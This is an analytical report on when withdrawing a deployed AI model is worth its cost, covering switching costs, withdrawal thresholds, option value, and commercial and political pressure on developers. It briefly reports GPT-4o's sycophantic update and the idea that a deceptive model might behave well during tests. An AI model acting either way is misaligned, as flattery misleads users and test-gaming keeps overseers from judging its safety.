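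Investors' surveys can also produce very different results. a16z, which has invested in OpenAI, found that OpenAI received about 56% of large companies' spending on models. Menlo, which has invested in Anthropic, put OpenAI's share at 27% for 2025 and Anthropic's at 40%. The two firms sampled different kinds of company, and a16z left out AI coding startups, which are heavy users of Anthropic's Claude. Each firm found that the developer it had invested in was ahead, though neither result is necessarily biased.

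### Spare suppliers or separate tasks

Even an accurate count of a company's AI suppliers doesn't measure how easily it could replace one of them. Suppose a company uses Claude to write software, GPT to answer customers and Gemini to translate documents. If it has already tested GPT on its software with good results, it could lose Claude and carry on the next day. If it has never tested a replacement, its programmers would have to start after Claude is gone, although customer service and translation would continue as before.

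Companies' stated reasons favour the second case. An earlier group of executives told a16z (2025) that they bought from several suppliers mainly because different models were better at different tasks, and less to avoid lock-in. In the 2026 survey, OpenAI led in general chatbots and customer support, and Anthropic led in software development and data analysis.

Usage data also suggest that many customers rely mainly on one model. Only 35.8% of applications on OpenRouter used two or more models in the latest month that Borri and colleagues studied, a slightly smaller share than at the start of 2025, and the typical application sent all its tokens to one model. The average OpenRouter account uses more than five models, but an account can run many applications. Among companies that buy models through Microsoft's cloud, Azure, Demirer and colleagues found that the share using a single model in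 a given month fell from over 75% in mid-2023 to just over 50% two years later. Yet most of the companies that used several still gave one of them more than 90% of their work, which the economists interpret as a sign that they were trying out the others. Azure sold almost nothing but OpenAI's models at the time, so this is evidence of reliance on one model rather than one supplier.

The more hopeful reading could still be right, because usage data don't show whether an application has a fallback model until it uses one. OpenRouter lets programmers name a fallback in advance. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) predicts that software that directs requests among several suppliers will lower switching costs over time, though it finds that many companies still depend on one supplier for particular work. Having several suppliers helps because the contracts and security reviews are already in place.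 The company in the example would still have to adapt and test its prompts and agents, which could take anything from an afternoon to several months.

Records of what happens to each application when its model suddenly stops working could settle whether companies have real substitutes. A company had one if its requests moved to another developer's model within hours and as many of its tasks succeeded as before. The success rate matters because an application can switch automatically to a model that does the job badly. Ordinary outages provide some of this evidence, but they tend to exaggerate lock-in because a customer that expects the service back soon may wait instead of switching. Planned retirements tend to understate it because customers get months to prepare. Surveys of executives could also help if they covered which replacement each company had tested for each important task, how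 recently, and how it performed.

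## When the cost of withdrawal outweighs the expected harm

Withdrawing a model is certain to hurt its customers, while leaving it running risks a harm that may never happen. The more heavily customers depend on the model, the more likely that harm has to be before withdrawal does more good than damage. A simple calculation shows how much more likely. All dollar figures below are invented.

### Adding up what customers lose

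A customer that loses a model can move its work to a substitute or stop the work until the model returns. Moving costs *s* once, which is the switching cost, plus *g* for each day that the substitute does the job less well. Stopping costs *v* a day, the value of the work itself. If the model is gone for *T* days and each customer takes the cheaper course, the withdrawal cost is:

*W* = the sum, over all customers, of the smaller of *s* + *gT* and *vT*

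Suppose a model has 10,000 identical customers, with *s* = $60,000, *g* = $1,000 and *v* = $10,000, and is withdrawn for 18 days. Moving to the substitute costs each customer $78,000 and stopping costs $180,000, so they all move and *W* is $780 million. Of that, $600 million is switching costs and $180 million comes from the substitute being worse.

If the model is gone for less than about a week, waiting for it is cheaper for customers than moving to another. A three-day withdrawal costs each customer $30,000, or $300 million in all. But customers can choose well only if they know how long the withdrawal will last. A customer that waits a week and then moves loses $141,000 over 18 days, almost twice what it would have lost by moving at once.

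Real customers would lose different amounts, and a few of them can account for most of the total. If 100 of the 10,000 customers are hospitals that cannot use a substitute until a regulator approves it, and each loses $500,000 a day, *W* rises to $1.67 billion. Keeping the model available to a short list of essential users, as in the scenarios by O'Brien and colleagues, would avoid the hospitals' losses, provided the model is safe enough when they use it.

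### How likely the harm has to be

Let *H* be the size of the harm in dollars and *p* the probability that it happens if the model stays available. Displacement, *d*, is the share of the avoided harm that returns because users move to another model with the same danger. A withdrawal does more good than damage if

*pH*(1 − *d*) > *W*

If *H* is $100 billion and there is no displacement, *p* has to exceed 0.78%. Only harm that the withdrawal would prevent belongs in *p*. If the developer fixes nothing during the 18 days, the withdrawal avoids only 18 days' worth of risk.

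The formula is more useful for showing what changes the threshold than for deciding a real case, because nobody can estimate *p* to a hundredth of a percentage point and putting a price on deaths is contentious. If *p* were exactly 0.78% every time, about 127 of every 128 withdrawals by a sensible developer would be false alarms. All 128 together would cost $100 billion, as much as the one catastrophe they prevented.

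O'Brien and colleagues recommend a low bar for mild measures and a high one for shutdown, partly because of false alarms. Suppose a filter on the model's outputs would prevent 80% of the harm and cost customers $50 million. The filter is worth using once *p* exceeds about 0.06%. Withdrawing the model would cost another $730 million and prevent the remaining $20 billion of harm, so *p* would have to exceed 3.65% to justify it. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) calls for technical methods to limit the disruption when a developer shuts a model down. A method that halved *W* would also halve the threshold.

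### When the harm comes back through another model

If half of the harm returns through other models, the threshold doubles to 1.56%. If 90% returns, the threshold is 7.8%, and if more than about 99.2% returns, a withdrawal would not be worth its cost even if the harm were certain.

Displacement can come close to 100%. After a harder-to-abuse version of the painkiller OxyContin entered the US market, many users turned to heroin. *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* (Evans, Lieber and Power, 2019) found that opioid consumption stopped rising in August 2010 and heroin deaths began to climb the next month. Heroin deaths grew most where heroin and opioids had been easier to get. Each opioid death that the change prevented was replaced by a heroin death.

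People who misuse AI models are not addicted to them, so some would probably give up if they lost the best one. Others would look for a substitute, and O'Brien and colleagues warned that less cautious rivals or open-weight models might soon offer one. Little misuse is likely to shift to other models if the danger is a fault in one particular model, but much is likely to shift if several models share the dangerous capability.

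Good substitutes therefore lower the cost of withdrawal but can also reduce the harm it prevents. Suppose a rival's model is just as capable and customers can move to it for $20,000 each. *W* falls from $780 million to $200 million. But if malicious users can move just as easily and *d* is 90%, the threshold rises from 0.78% to 2%. Withdrawing the rival's model too would reduce displacement, but it would also take away the customers' substitute.

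### How the threshold changes as a model spreads

Suppose the developer had discovered the danger earlier, when the model had 500 customers and moving cost each of them only $5,000. Each would have lost $23,000 over the 18 days, so *W* would have been $11.5 million. With *H* still at $100 billion, the threshold would have been about 0.01%.

One objection is that a model with fewer users can also do less harm. If harm is proportional to the number of customers, *H* is only $5 billion at the early stage and the threshold is 0.23%. That is still lower than 0.78%, but the gap is much smaller.

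| How the harm depends on the number of customers | Threshold with 500 customers | Threshold with 10,000 customers |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.01% | 0.78% |
| In proportion | 0.23% | 0.78% |
| With the square of the number | 4.6% | 0.78% |

When harm is proportional to the number of customers, adding customers raises the cost of withdrawal and the expected harm by the same proportion, so the threshold doesn't change. It rises from 0.23% to 0.78% only because each customer's switching cost has grown from $5,000 to $60,000.

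How harm grows with the number of customers depends on the danger. Someone who wants help making a biological weapon needs only one account, so that risk may hardly depend on how many customers the model has. Harm from bad medical advice probably rises roughly in proportion to use. If a fault could disable thousands of companies at once, and each failure made the others worse, harm might grow faster than the number of customers. The threshold for withdrawal could then fall as the model spreads, and the developer should become more willing to withdraw it.

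### Why evidence of danger comes late

In 1980, the technology scholar David Collingridge described what he called the dilemma of control. When a technology is new, people can still change its course but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Genus and Stirling quote him in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". He called the cost of correcting a mistaken decision the control cost. If the mistake was to release a dangerous model, *W* is a large part of that cost.

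Collingridge studied high-rise housing, nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the space shuttle. He linked the high cost of controlling these technologies to long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and reliance on specialised infrastructure. A frontier model fits this list in an unusual way, because most of the slow and expensive changes would be to what customers have built around it, not to the model itself.

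Evidence about an AI model comes late partly because it emerges only as people use the model. Some dangers also take time to develop, as O'Brien and colleagues point out, and a deceptive model might recognise a test and behave well until it was over.

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) presents a mathematical model in which, if a technology is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the share of possible users who have adopted it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an AI model is dangerous. If nothing goes wrong, that chance falls only to about 9.5% when 5% of possible users have adopted the model, and to 5.3% when half have. A small trial without incidents is therefore weak evidence of safety, while a large one is stronger evidence but leaves many more customers dependent on the model.

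*Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) questions the dilemma's assumptions about timing, knowledge and power, and notes that Collingridge himself criticised it and proposed ways to keep technology controllable. Genus and Stirling add that past decisions about similar technologies can help people avoid big mistakes before they know much about a new one. Laboratory tests and experience with earlier AI models can also help in this way, and the dilemma applies less as they reveal more dangers before release.

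### What it is worth to keep a choice open

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) showed that, in environmental planning, uncertainty of this kind is a reason to avoid steps that are hard to undo. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. A planner who replaces the uncertain future benefits with their average, and ignores the chance to learn more later, will take the irreversible step too often, even if the planner doesn't mind risk.

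Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the reasoning with two periods. A planner who waits can pick the better course in each case once the facts are known. One who has to decide now must pick whichever course is better on average. The difference between the two results is the option value:

option value = average of the best result in each case − best average result

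The value of learning the facts is never negative, because the planner can still do whatever looked best before. It is zero if the planner would do the same thing whatever the facts turned out to be.

The same reasoning applies to a developer that can release a model to everyone now or to a small group first. Suppose the model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and the developer will know after a year whether it is. A wide release brings $60 million of benefits in the first year and a staged release brings $10 million. If the model is safe, everyone uses it in the second year, which brings another $100 million after either type of release. If it is dangerous, the developer withdraws it, which costs $300 million after a wide release but only $10 million after a staged one.

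| Release | Total if safe (80%) | Total if dangerous (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | $160 million | −$240 million | $80 million |
| Staged | $110 million | $0 | $88 million |

The staged release gives up $50 million in the first year, but it has a 20% chance of avoiding a $290 million loss. That chance is worth $58 million on average, which is the option value. A developer that ignored what it would learn from the staged release would count only the $50 million it gave up and choose the wide release. If the chance of danger were 10% instead of 20%, the wide release would be better, at $120 million against $99 million for the staged release.

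The example assumes that the small group is certain to reveal the danger. If it had only a 5% chance of doing so, the developer would usually release a dangerous model to everyone and then have to withdraw it. The staged release would then be worth about $33 million, far less than the wide one. A staged release would be justified only if the small group revealed the danger at least 86% of the time.

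Gans uses this dependence on real-world use to argue for faster adoption, as long as people can undo it. Suppose a technology brings $1 of benefit a year, does $5 of damage a year if it is harmful, and next year counts for 90% as much as this one. In his model, if using the technology would teach people nothing about the harm, society should adopt it when the chance of harm is below 20%. If full adoption would reveal the harm and people could then stop at no cost, adoption is worthwhile up to a 32% chance. When people cannot stop, someone already inclined to adopt should go more slowly, though a sceptic might still adopt a little to learn. Gans's argument for fast release is therefore strongest when withdrawal would cost little.

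Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) reach a more cautious conclusion in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. They assume that society learns about a possible disaster over time, whether or not anyone uses the technology, and that some industries that adopt it will be unable to stop using it. In one illustration, the technology has a 20% chance of leading to a disaster, and half of the industries using it would then be stuck with it. The best path takes about 40 years to reach full adoption. If the technology improves faster, it takes almost 60, because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. These figures depend heavily on the assumptions, and if people learn mainly by using a technology, a long delay would teach them much less.

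A later paper, *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, concludes that the 1974 result holds more widely than economists had recognised but can fail when people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of how companies adopt AI, repeats an earlier warning that a series of steps creates a real option only if a meaningful decision remains. A staged release therefore has no option value if the developer will expand it whatever the first customers discover.

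### What the developer stands to lose

A developer bears only part of *W* and only part of *H*. Suppose the withdrawal in the main example would cost the developer $100 million, and it would bear only $2 billion of the $100 billion harm because courts could not make it pay more than it has. The developer would then gain from withdrawing the model only if *p* exceeded 5%, while society would gain if *p* exceeded 0.78%. If *p* were 2%, the developer would keep the model available even though withdrawing it would prevent far more expected harm than it caused.

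When customers take their business to a rival, the rival gains some of the profit that the developer loses. That part of the loss is not a loss to society, so it gives the developer a reason to hesitate to withdraw the model that society does not share.

A developer can also withdraw a model too readily. If it would lose only $20 million by withdrawing and expected a catastrophe to cost it $10 billion, it would withdraw once *p* exceeded 0.2%, while its customers would bear most of the $780 million. It might also ignore displacement, since nobody is likely to blame it for harm done with a rival's model. If half of the harm would return that way, society's threshold would double without necessarily changing the developer's.

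Acemoglu and Lensman expect that companies will tend to use a technology too soon, because they count only the damage they suffer themselves. In their main model, they assume that companies stop after a disaster if they can. They add in a footnote that, without this assumption, some companies would continue even if they could stop. These companies use the technology, so they resemble a developer's customers more than the developer. A customer deciding how deeply to build an AI model into its work will probably consider its own switching cost, but deeper integration also adds to *W*, which makes the AI model harder to withdraw when withdrawal would be best for everyone.

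Customers have some reason of their own to delay full deployment. In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, a company that runs a limited trial learns how to use AI in its business and can still decide later whether to pay for full deployment. If many customers did this, they would become dependent on the model more slowly while evidence about it accumulated.

Governments could also bring private thresholds closer to society's. Acemoglu and Lensman propose a tax on the use of a risky technology, equal to the expected social damage minus the part its users would bear. Gans finds that making companies liable for harm afterwards often works better than restricting them in advance. In the example, the developer's threshold would match society's if it had to bear about $13 billion of the harm instead of $2 billion. Liability could not have that effect on a company with less than $13 billion unless the company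 also had to carry insurance.

### When leaving the model running is right

A high *W* can be a good reason not to withdraw a model, because customers would lose real benefits. If *p* is 0.3%, the expected harm in the main example is $300 million and a withdrawal would cost $780 million. Withdrawing the model would therefore leave society $480 million worse off, and customers would be right to object. Gans similarly notes in a footnote that if a technology's benefits exceed its damage, it is best to keep using it even after the damage is known.

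In the example, $600 million of *W* is the cost of moving to a substitute, and only $180 million reflects how much better the model is than that substitute. If each customer could have moved for $5,000, *W* would have been $230 million, and withdrawing the model would have been right at the same *p* of 0.3%. Once customers have built their systems, the cost of moving is as real as any other loss, but different choices by customers and developers earlier on could have kept it low.

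Waiting for better evidence can also change whether the developer should withdraw the model. Suppose *p* is 0.8%, just above the threshold, so withdrawing the model today would be right. The developer instead investigates for two weeks, and 200 new customers join each week. If each adds $78,000 to *W* and the possible harm stays at $100 billion, the threshold rises to 0.81%. If the investigation finds nothing new, the developer should now leave the model running, although the danger hasn't changed.

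## Commercial pressure on the developer

Most of the harm from a withdrawal falls on customers, and it affects the developer mainly through how they respond. They may stop paying, ask for refunds, move to a rival or demand better terms before renewing. How much this hurts the developer depends on the bills it still has to pay and on what its investors expect. The most detailed public account of these pressures is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October before its initial public offering.

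### Lost sales and lost customers

*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $183 million a day. At that rate, switching off every Claude model for 18 days would cost about $3.3 billion in sales. Withdrawing one model would cost much less. If that model earned a third of the revenue and half of that spending moved to Anthropic's other models, the loss over 18 days would be about $550 million. Anthropic could absorb either loss with its cash and short-term investments, which total about $131 billion.

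Refunds would probably add little to the cost of withdrawing a model. Fried (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* that many customers pay for what they use, so their payments stop when the model is withdrawn. Subscribers who have paid in advance have a stronger claim to a partial refund.

Customers' spending on a model is a poor guide to what they would lose if the developer withdrew it. Half of the Fortune 500 pay Anthropic $100,000 a year, but in the third quarter this spending made up less than 0.1% of their total expenses. A company can depend heavily on a model that costs it little, so the developer's lost sales may be only a small part of *W*.

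Losing customers permanently is a greater risk to a developer, and lock-in can reduce it. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, describes Claude Code, the company's programming tool, as so deeply built into customers' systems for testing and releasing software that a better rival model would not dislodge it. PitchBook estimates that a lead on performance tests has a half-life of six to twelve months, and expects switching costs to last longer. Such customers will probably wait out a short withdrawal. But if it lasts long enough to make them switch, they will rebuild their work around a rival's model, and the same switching costs will discourage them from returning. The pressure on the developer therefore rises sharply around the time customers stop waiting.

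A few large customers could account for much of the revenue a developer loses if customers leave. *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (McEachran, 2026) reports that two unnamed customers each provided 12% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025. In the first nine months of 2026, the five largest together provided about 25%, and none provided more than 10%. Anthropic now depends less on its largest customers, though it told investors that some customers' shares could rise again. Nearly half of its sales also go through cloud companies, chiefly Amazon and Google, where customers can buy a rival's model instead.

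The US Defense Department shows how fast a large customer can leave. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-June, the department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models since their dispute over military uses of Claude earlier in the year. The department had decided to leave, so ordinary customers might move more slowly. It also said it would no longer rely on a single AI provider, so Anthropic could not expect to win back all of that work even if the dispute ended.

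Some of Anthropic's customers were already looking for a reason to leave. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reports a consultant's claim that one client accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month. Matt Rogers, the head of the technology company Mill, called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential". A withdrawal would push such customers to test cheaper models immediately.

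Even restrictions on misuse cost money. Anthropic disclosed that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who were breaking its policies or terms of service. Some outside experts believe much of this revenue came from distillation, which means querying a model an immense number of times to train another. If the share was the same in the third quarter, blocking all of these customers would have cost Anthropic between $840 million and $1.2 billion that quarter.

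### Fixed bills and investors' expectations

A developer's sales can fall overnight, but it has usually committed to buying computing power years ahead. Fried cites $637 billion for Anthropic's total commitments, while Mowshowitz puts them at roughly $800 billion. Some of the contracts require minimum payments regardless of how much capacity the company uses. In early October, *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026) reported an earlier total of at least $518 billion, 80% of which Anthropic could not cancel.

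According to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026), Anthropic warned investors that failing to meet some of its obligations could put it in default on others. It might then have to repay debts early and could lose access to the computers it needs. Anthropic expects its payments to SpaceX for computing to reach $3.1 billion a month, or more than half of its third-quarter revenue. Either side can end that contract with 90 days' notice, which is unusually flexible.

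Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, its profit from running the business as a share of revenue, was 11% in the third quarter. If revenue fell by 11% and costs stayed the same, that profit would disappear. A short withdrawal may do less damage, because the developer can use the idle computers to run other models or train new ones. Anthropic has said that it underestimated its computing needs in the past, so it might have plenty of work for them. The damage would be much greater if customers left for good and the company still had to make fixed payments for computers it no longer needed.

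Investors care more about future sales than about a few weeks' revenue. Before the share sale, estimates of Anthropic's value ranged from $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. Its third-quarter revenue was 45% higher than the previous quarter's, but Mowshowitz calls this slow growth for the company and says its value in prediction markets fell by about 4% on the news. A 4% fall from $1.5 trillion is $60 billion, about 18 times the revenue Anthropic would lose by switching off every model for 18 days. If investors took a withdrawal as a sign of slower growth, their reaction could cost the company's owners far more than the withdrawal itself. Investors might instead treat it as one bad month and hardly react.

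Shareholders would struggle to force Anthropic to keep a model running. The company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose and the interests of people it affects. A trust with no financial stake can generally choose most of the directors, and the founders control 50.1% of the votes on other matters. But shareholders can still sell their shares, and if that lowers the share price, raising money becomes more expensive.

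Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that government actions like the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June could happen again and cause "significant reputational harm" whatever the outcome, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). It also warned that its dispute with the Defense Department could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts (Nolan, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). Such protection could make the next withdrawal more expensive.

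Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from investor lawsuits, so these warnings are weak evidence of how likely the losses are. The June suspension seems to have done limited damage, since sales rose by 45% the following quarter, though nobody knows how much they would have risen without it. Mowshowitz links the slower growth to several Claude models that users disliked and to an impressive competitor from OpenAI.

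### An update that lasted four days

OpenAI has reversed itself quickly when a model behaved badly. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it rolled out an update of GPT-4o to ChatGPT's users. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that this could raise concerns about users' mental health and emotional reliance on the model.

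Users' approval had helped cause the problem. OpenAI had begun using their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, and it thinks this probably made the model more agreeable. The small group of users who tried the update before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific pre-release test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users, which it later described as "the wrong call".

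Staff monitored use of the update over the weekend and by Sunday saw that something was wrong. Late that night, they quickly reduced much of the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT gives the model. On Monday 28 April, they began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so having so many users did not in itself make the rollback difficult.

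### Why GPT-4o came back

Removing GPT-4o altogether was much harder. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, but restored it within 24 hours after many requests from paying customers, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move work such as generating creative ideas, and preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. The company used their feedback to change the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and gave users controls for warmth and enthusiasm.

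On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That figure understates how many people might have wanted it, because OpenAI had brought the model back only for paying subscribers (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026). Some users tried to build their own versions before the deadline, according to *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). OpenAI went ahead with the removal this time, but left the model available through the API.

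When OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, users went back to the version they had been using the week before and had almost nothing to relearn. In August, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, which had been in ChatGPT since May 2024, with an unfamiliar model and gave users no time to adapt. Those who complained were paying for the service and could cancel. By the following February, OpenAI had given them six more months with GPT-4o and had built some of what they missed into its newer models. The final retirement was easier because users found it less difficult to switch.

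OpenAI removed GPT-4o in August as a product decision, not because it thought the model was dangerous. The reversal shows that a developer will give way to customers over such a decision, but it is much weaker evidence of what a developer would do after discovering a serious danger. OpenAI might have kept to its decision if it had believed that the model was harming people.

Even so, some users probably wanted GPT-4o back for a milder form of the behaviour that OpenAI had rolled back in April, since The Decoder describes the model as known for its people-pleasing manner. If people like a model for a dangerous trait, the users most exposed to the danger may object most strongly to the model's withdrawal. If OpenAI had noticed the sycophancy after a year instead of a weekend, many users might have become attached to the updated model too.

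### Holding back a model before release

A developer can avoid commercial pressure from locked-in customers by never releasing the model. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, Axios, 24 November 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the companies' strongest internal models could be safely released, because the models had proved difficult or even impossible to control in tests. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use.

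Employees who understood the possible consequences of releasing these models told Axios they feared executives would put profits ahead of safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said, "we may slow down or hold back even when it costs us". The employees spoke anonymously about a decision executives had not yet made, and Axios did not report what share of either company's staff agreed with them. Even so, the report is evidence that people close to these decisions doubt their employers will resist commercial pressure.

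Holding back an unreleased model doesn't disrupt customers' work, but the developer can still lose business if a rival releases something better. For example, if Anthropic's revenue would have grown by another 45% in the next quarter, but a delayed model cut that growth in half, quarterly revenue would be $20.6 billion instead of $24.4 billion. The $3.8 billion difference is more than the company would lose by switching off all its models for 18 days.

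Anthropic has told investors that its success depends largely on developing the best frontier models, and warned them that those models' abilities may advance faster than it can develop safety measures for them. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will not slow down alone, beyond letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and that it wants any wider slowdown to cover the whole industry. But it did delay the first stage of training a new model by more than a month to protect the model's weights from theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026).

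A developer that keeps a model for its own staff can use it to build the next one, which partly makes up for the lost sales. The danger remains inside the company, however, and Anthropic told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The developer may also come to depend on the model. According to the prospectus, Anthropic's models write a large and growing share of its code and do more and more of its research, including safety research. If one of them proved dangerous, switching it off would disrupt the company's work even if no customer had ever used it.

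### Commercial reasons to withdraw early

Commercial interests can also favour caution. Routine retirements seldom cause a crisis. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on the same day as GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, o4-mini and two versions of GPT-5. Business customers could keep using some older models for a limited period while they adapted, according to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*. Customers therefore know that every model will eventually be retired, and many have already replaced one. But in a planned retirement, the developer chooses the date and has a successor ready. It may have neither advantage when its newest model turns out to be dangerous.

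A disaster could cost the developer far more than an outage. Anthropic warned investors that the insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. Without enough insurance, the company would have to pay claims from its own assets, and a company worth more than a trillion dollars could lose far more than the $2 billion borne by the company in the earlier example. Anthropic could also lose its customers' trust. Because it listed these dangers in its prospectus, it would find it hard to argue afterwards that nobody had foreseen them.

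Suppose a disaster would destroy half the value of a $1.5 trillion company, a loss of $750 billion. If withdrawing the model would cost the company only $3.3 billion in sales, its owners would gain from withdrawing it once the chance of disaster exceeded about 0.4%, which would give them a strong commercial reason to act early. But if investors also cut the company's valuation by 4%, the withdrawal would cost its owners more than $60 billion, and they would gain only if the chance of disaster exceeded about 8%. A developer could lower that threshold by persuading investors beforehand that occasional withdrawals are a normal part of its business.

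The threat of liability and lost trust puts the most pressure on a developer when people can trace the harm to its model. Anyone with an account could see that ChatGPT had become too flattering, so OpenAI had strong reason to fix it quickly. If a model helps someone break into a company's computers, the victim may never learn which model it was, or that the attacker used one at all. The developer might then face no liability or loss of trust for leaving the model available, but it would still lose sales and customers by withdrawing it.

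## Political pressure and the legal power to order a withdrawal

Customers who lose access to a model can complain to politicians as well as to the developer. Politicians are likely to hear from these customers sooner than from the people the withdrawal protects, most of whom never learn they were in danger.

### Why users organise faster than the public

The economist Mancur Olson explained this imbalance in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). When a group campaigns for something that would benefit all its members, each member gains from success whether or not they helped, so many leave the work to others. Olson argued that small groups whose members each have a lot at stake overcome this problem more easily than large groups whose members each have a little. A member will even act alone if their share of the gain outweighs the money and effort required.

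In the earlier example, withdrawing a model costs 10,000 customers $78,000 each, or $780 million in total. Suppose the model has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm. The withdrawal is worthwhile because it prevents $1 billion of expected harm, but that is only about $3 for each of roughly 340 million Americans, too little for any of them to hire a lobbyist. If one of the customers is a hospital that would lose $9 million, it might pay for a campaign by itself. A $1 million campaign with a 20% chance of keeping the model available would be worth $1.8 million to the hospital, and the other customers would benefit for free.

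Customers also lose the service on the same day, know whom to blame and often already belong to trade associations or professional networks. Less than a week after the US government's order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, more than 100 senior cybersecurity experts from the US and allied countries published an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. The experts believed that the withdrawal itself put people at risk, because defenders use such models to find software flaws before attackers do.

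A diffuse risk can still draw organized opposition, because a few donors can pay for an advocacy group on behalf of everyone who faces it. When Politico published a draft AI safety bill by Anthropic in October 2026, safety advocates attacked it within days as too weak, and Anthropic promised to rewrite part of it. But that dispute was over a proposal, and the advocates faced no customers who had just lost a service and wanted it back.

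### When the government is a customer

A government that uses a model is among the customers disrupted by its withdrawal. Its agencies can object from inside government without organising a campaign. They may also disagree with each other. While the Defense Department was treating Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, the company's engineers were reportedly helping the National Security Agency use Mythos in cyber operations, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). A court later struck down the Defense Department's blacklisting of the company, according to Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026).

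A government can also learn about a model's dangers by using it. American security agencies said in June that Mythos had found exploitable flaws in highly sensitive government systems in only a few hours (Bertuzzi, 2026, *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models*).

A government can exempt itself from the losses it imposes on others. When the US government first relaxed its order, on 26 June, it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected American agencies and large companies. Fable 5, the same underlying model with more safeguards, returned to the public on 1 July. There is a reasonable case for this sequence, because a small group of known users is easier to supervise and may need the model for defence. Still, a government that keeps its access has less reason to care what everyone else loses, and may be slow to stop using a dangerous model itself.

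### The comparison with banks

Governments have long faced a similar problem with banks. If a large bank collapses, companies may be unable to pay their staff and other banks may lose what they lent it, so governments often rescue it. Investors who expect a rescue lend to the bank at lower interest rates, which encourages it to take bigger risks. Similarly, an AI developer that expects its model to become too important for any government to switch off has less reason to test it thoroughly before release.

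Silicon Valley Bank failed on Friday 10 March 2023. More than 90% of its deposits were uninsured, and many belonged to technology startups. Some of the startups' investors publicly demanded help over the weekend, and by Sunday evening the US government had promised to protect every depositor. Officials said they feared runs on other banks, and that fear may have influenced them more than the lobbying did.

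The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires large US banks to write resolution plans, known as living wills. Each plan explains how the bank could fail without a public rescue or serious damage to the financial system. It covers which services must continue, who could take them over and where the money would come from. Regulators can reject a plan, impose stricter rules on the bank and eventually make it sell parts of its business. In 2016, they rejected the plans of five large banks, including JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America.

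An AI developer could write a similar plan for each widely used model, listing the customers that cannot safely stop work, a fallback model for each, and the order in which to cut off access. A regulator could require the developer to rehearse the plan. A bank's resolution plan, however, keeps essential services running while the owners lose their money. If an AI model is dangerous, the service itself has to stop, so a new owner would not help. A government can also cover lost deposits overnight, but it cannot provide a substitute model unless a suitable one exists.

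Even plans for handling a bank's failure may go unused in a crisis. Swiss authorities had one for Credit Suisse in March 2023, but arranged a takeover by UBS with public guarantees instead, because they feared that carrying out the plan would cause a wider financial crisis. A government might be just as reluctant to rely on a withdrawal plan that nobody had tried on a model in use.

### Who can order a withdrawal

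| Legal power | Who decides | What they must show | Whether users' losses count |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | The European Commission | That the measure is "necessary and appropriate" | Not mentioned, but the measure must be proportionate |
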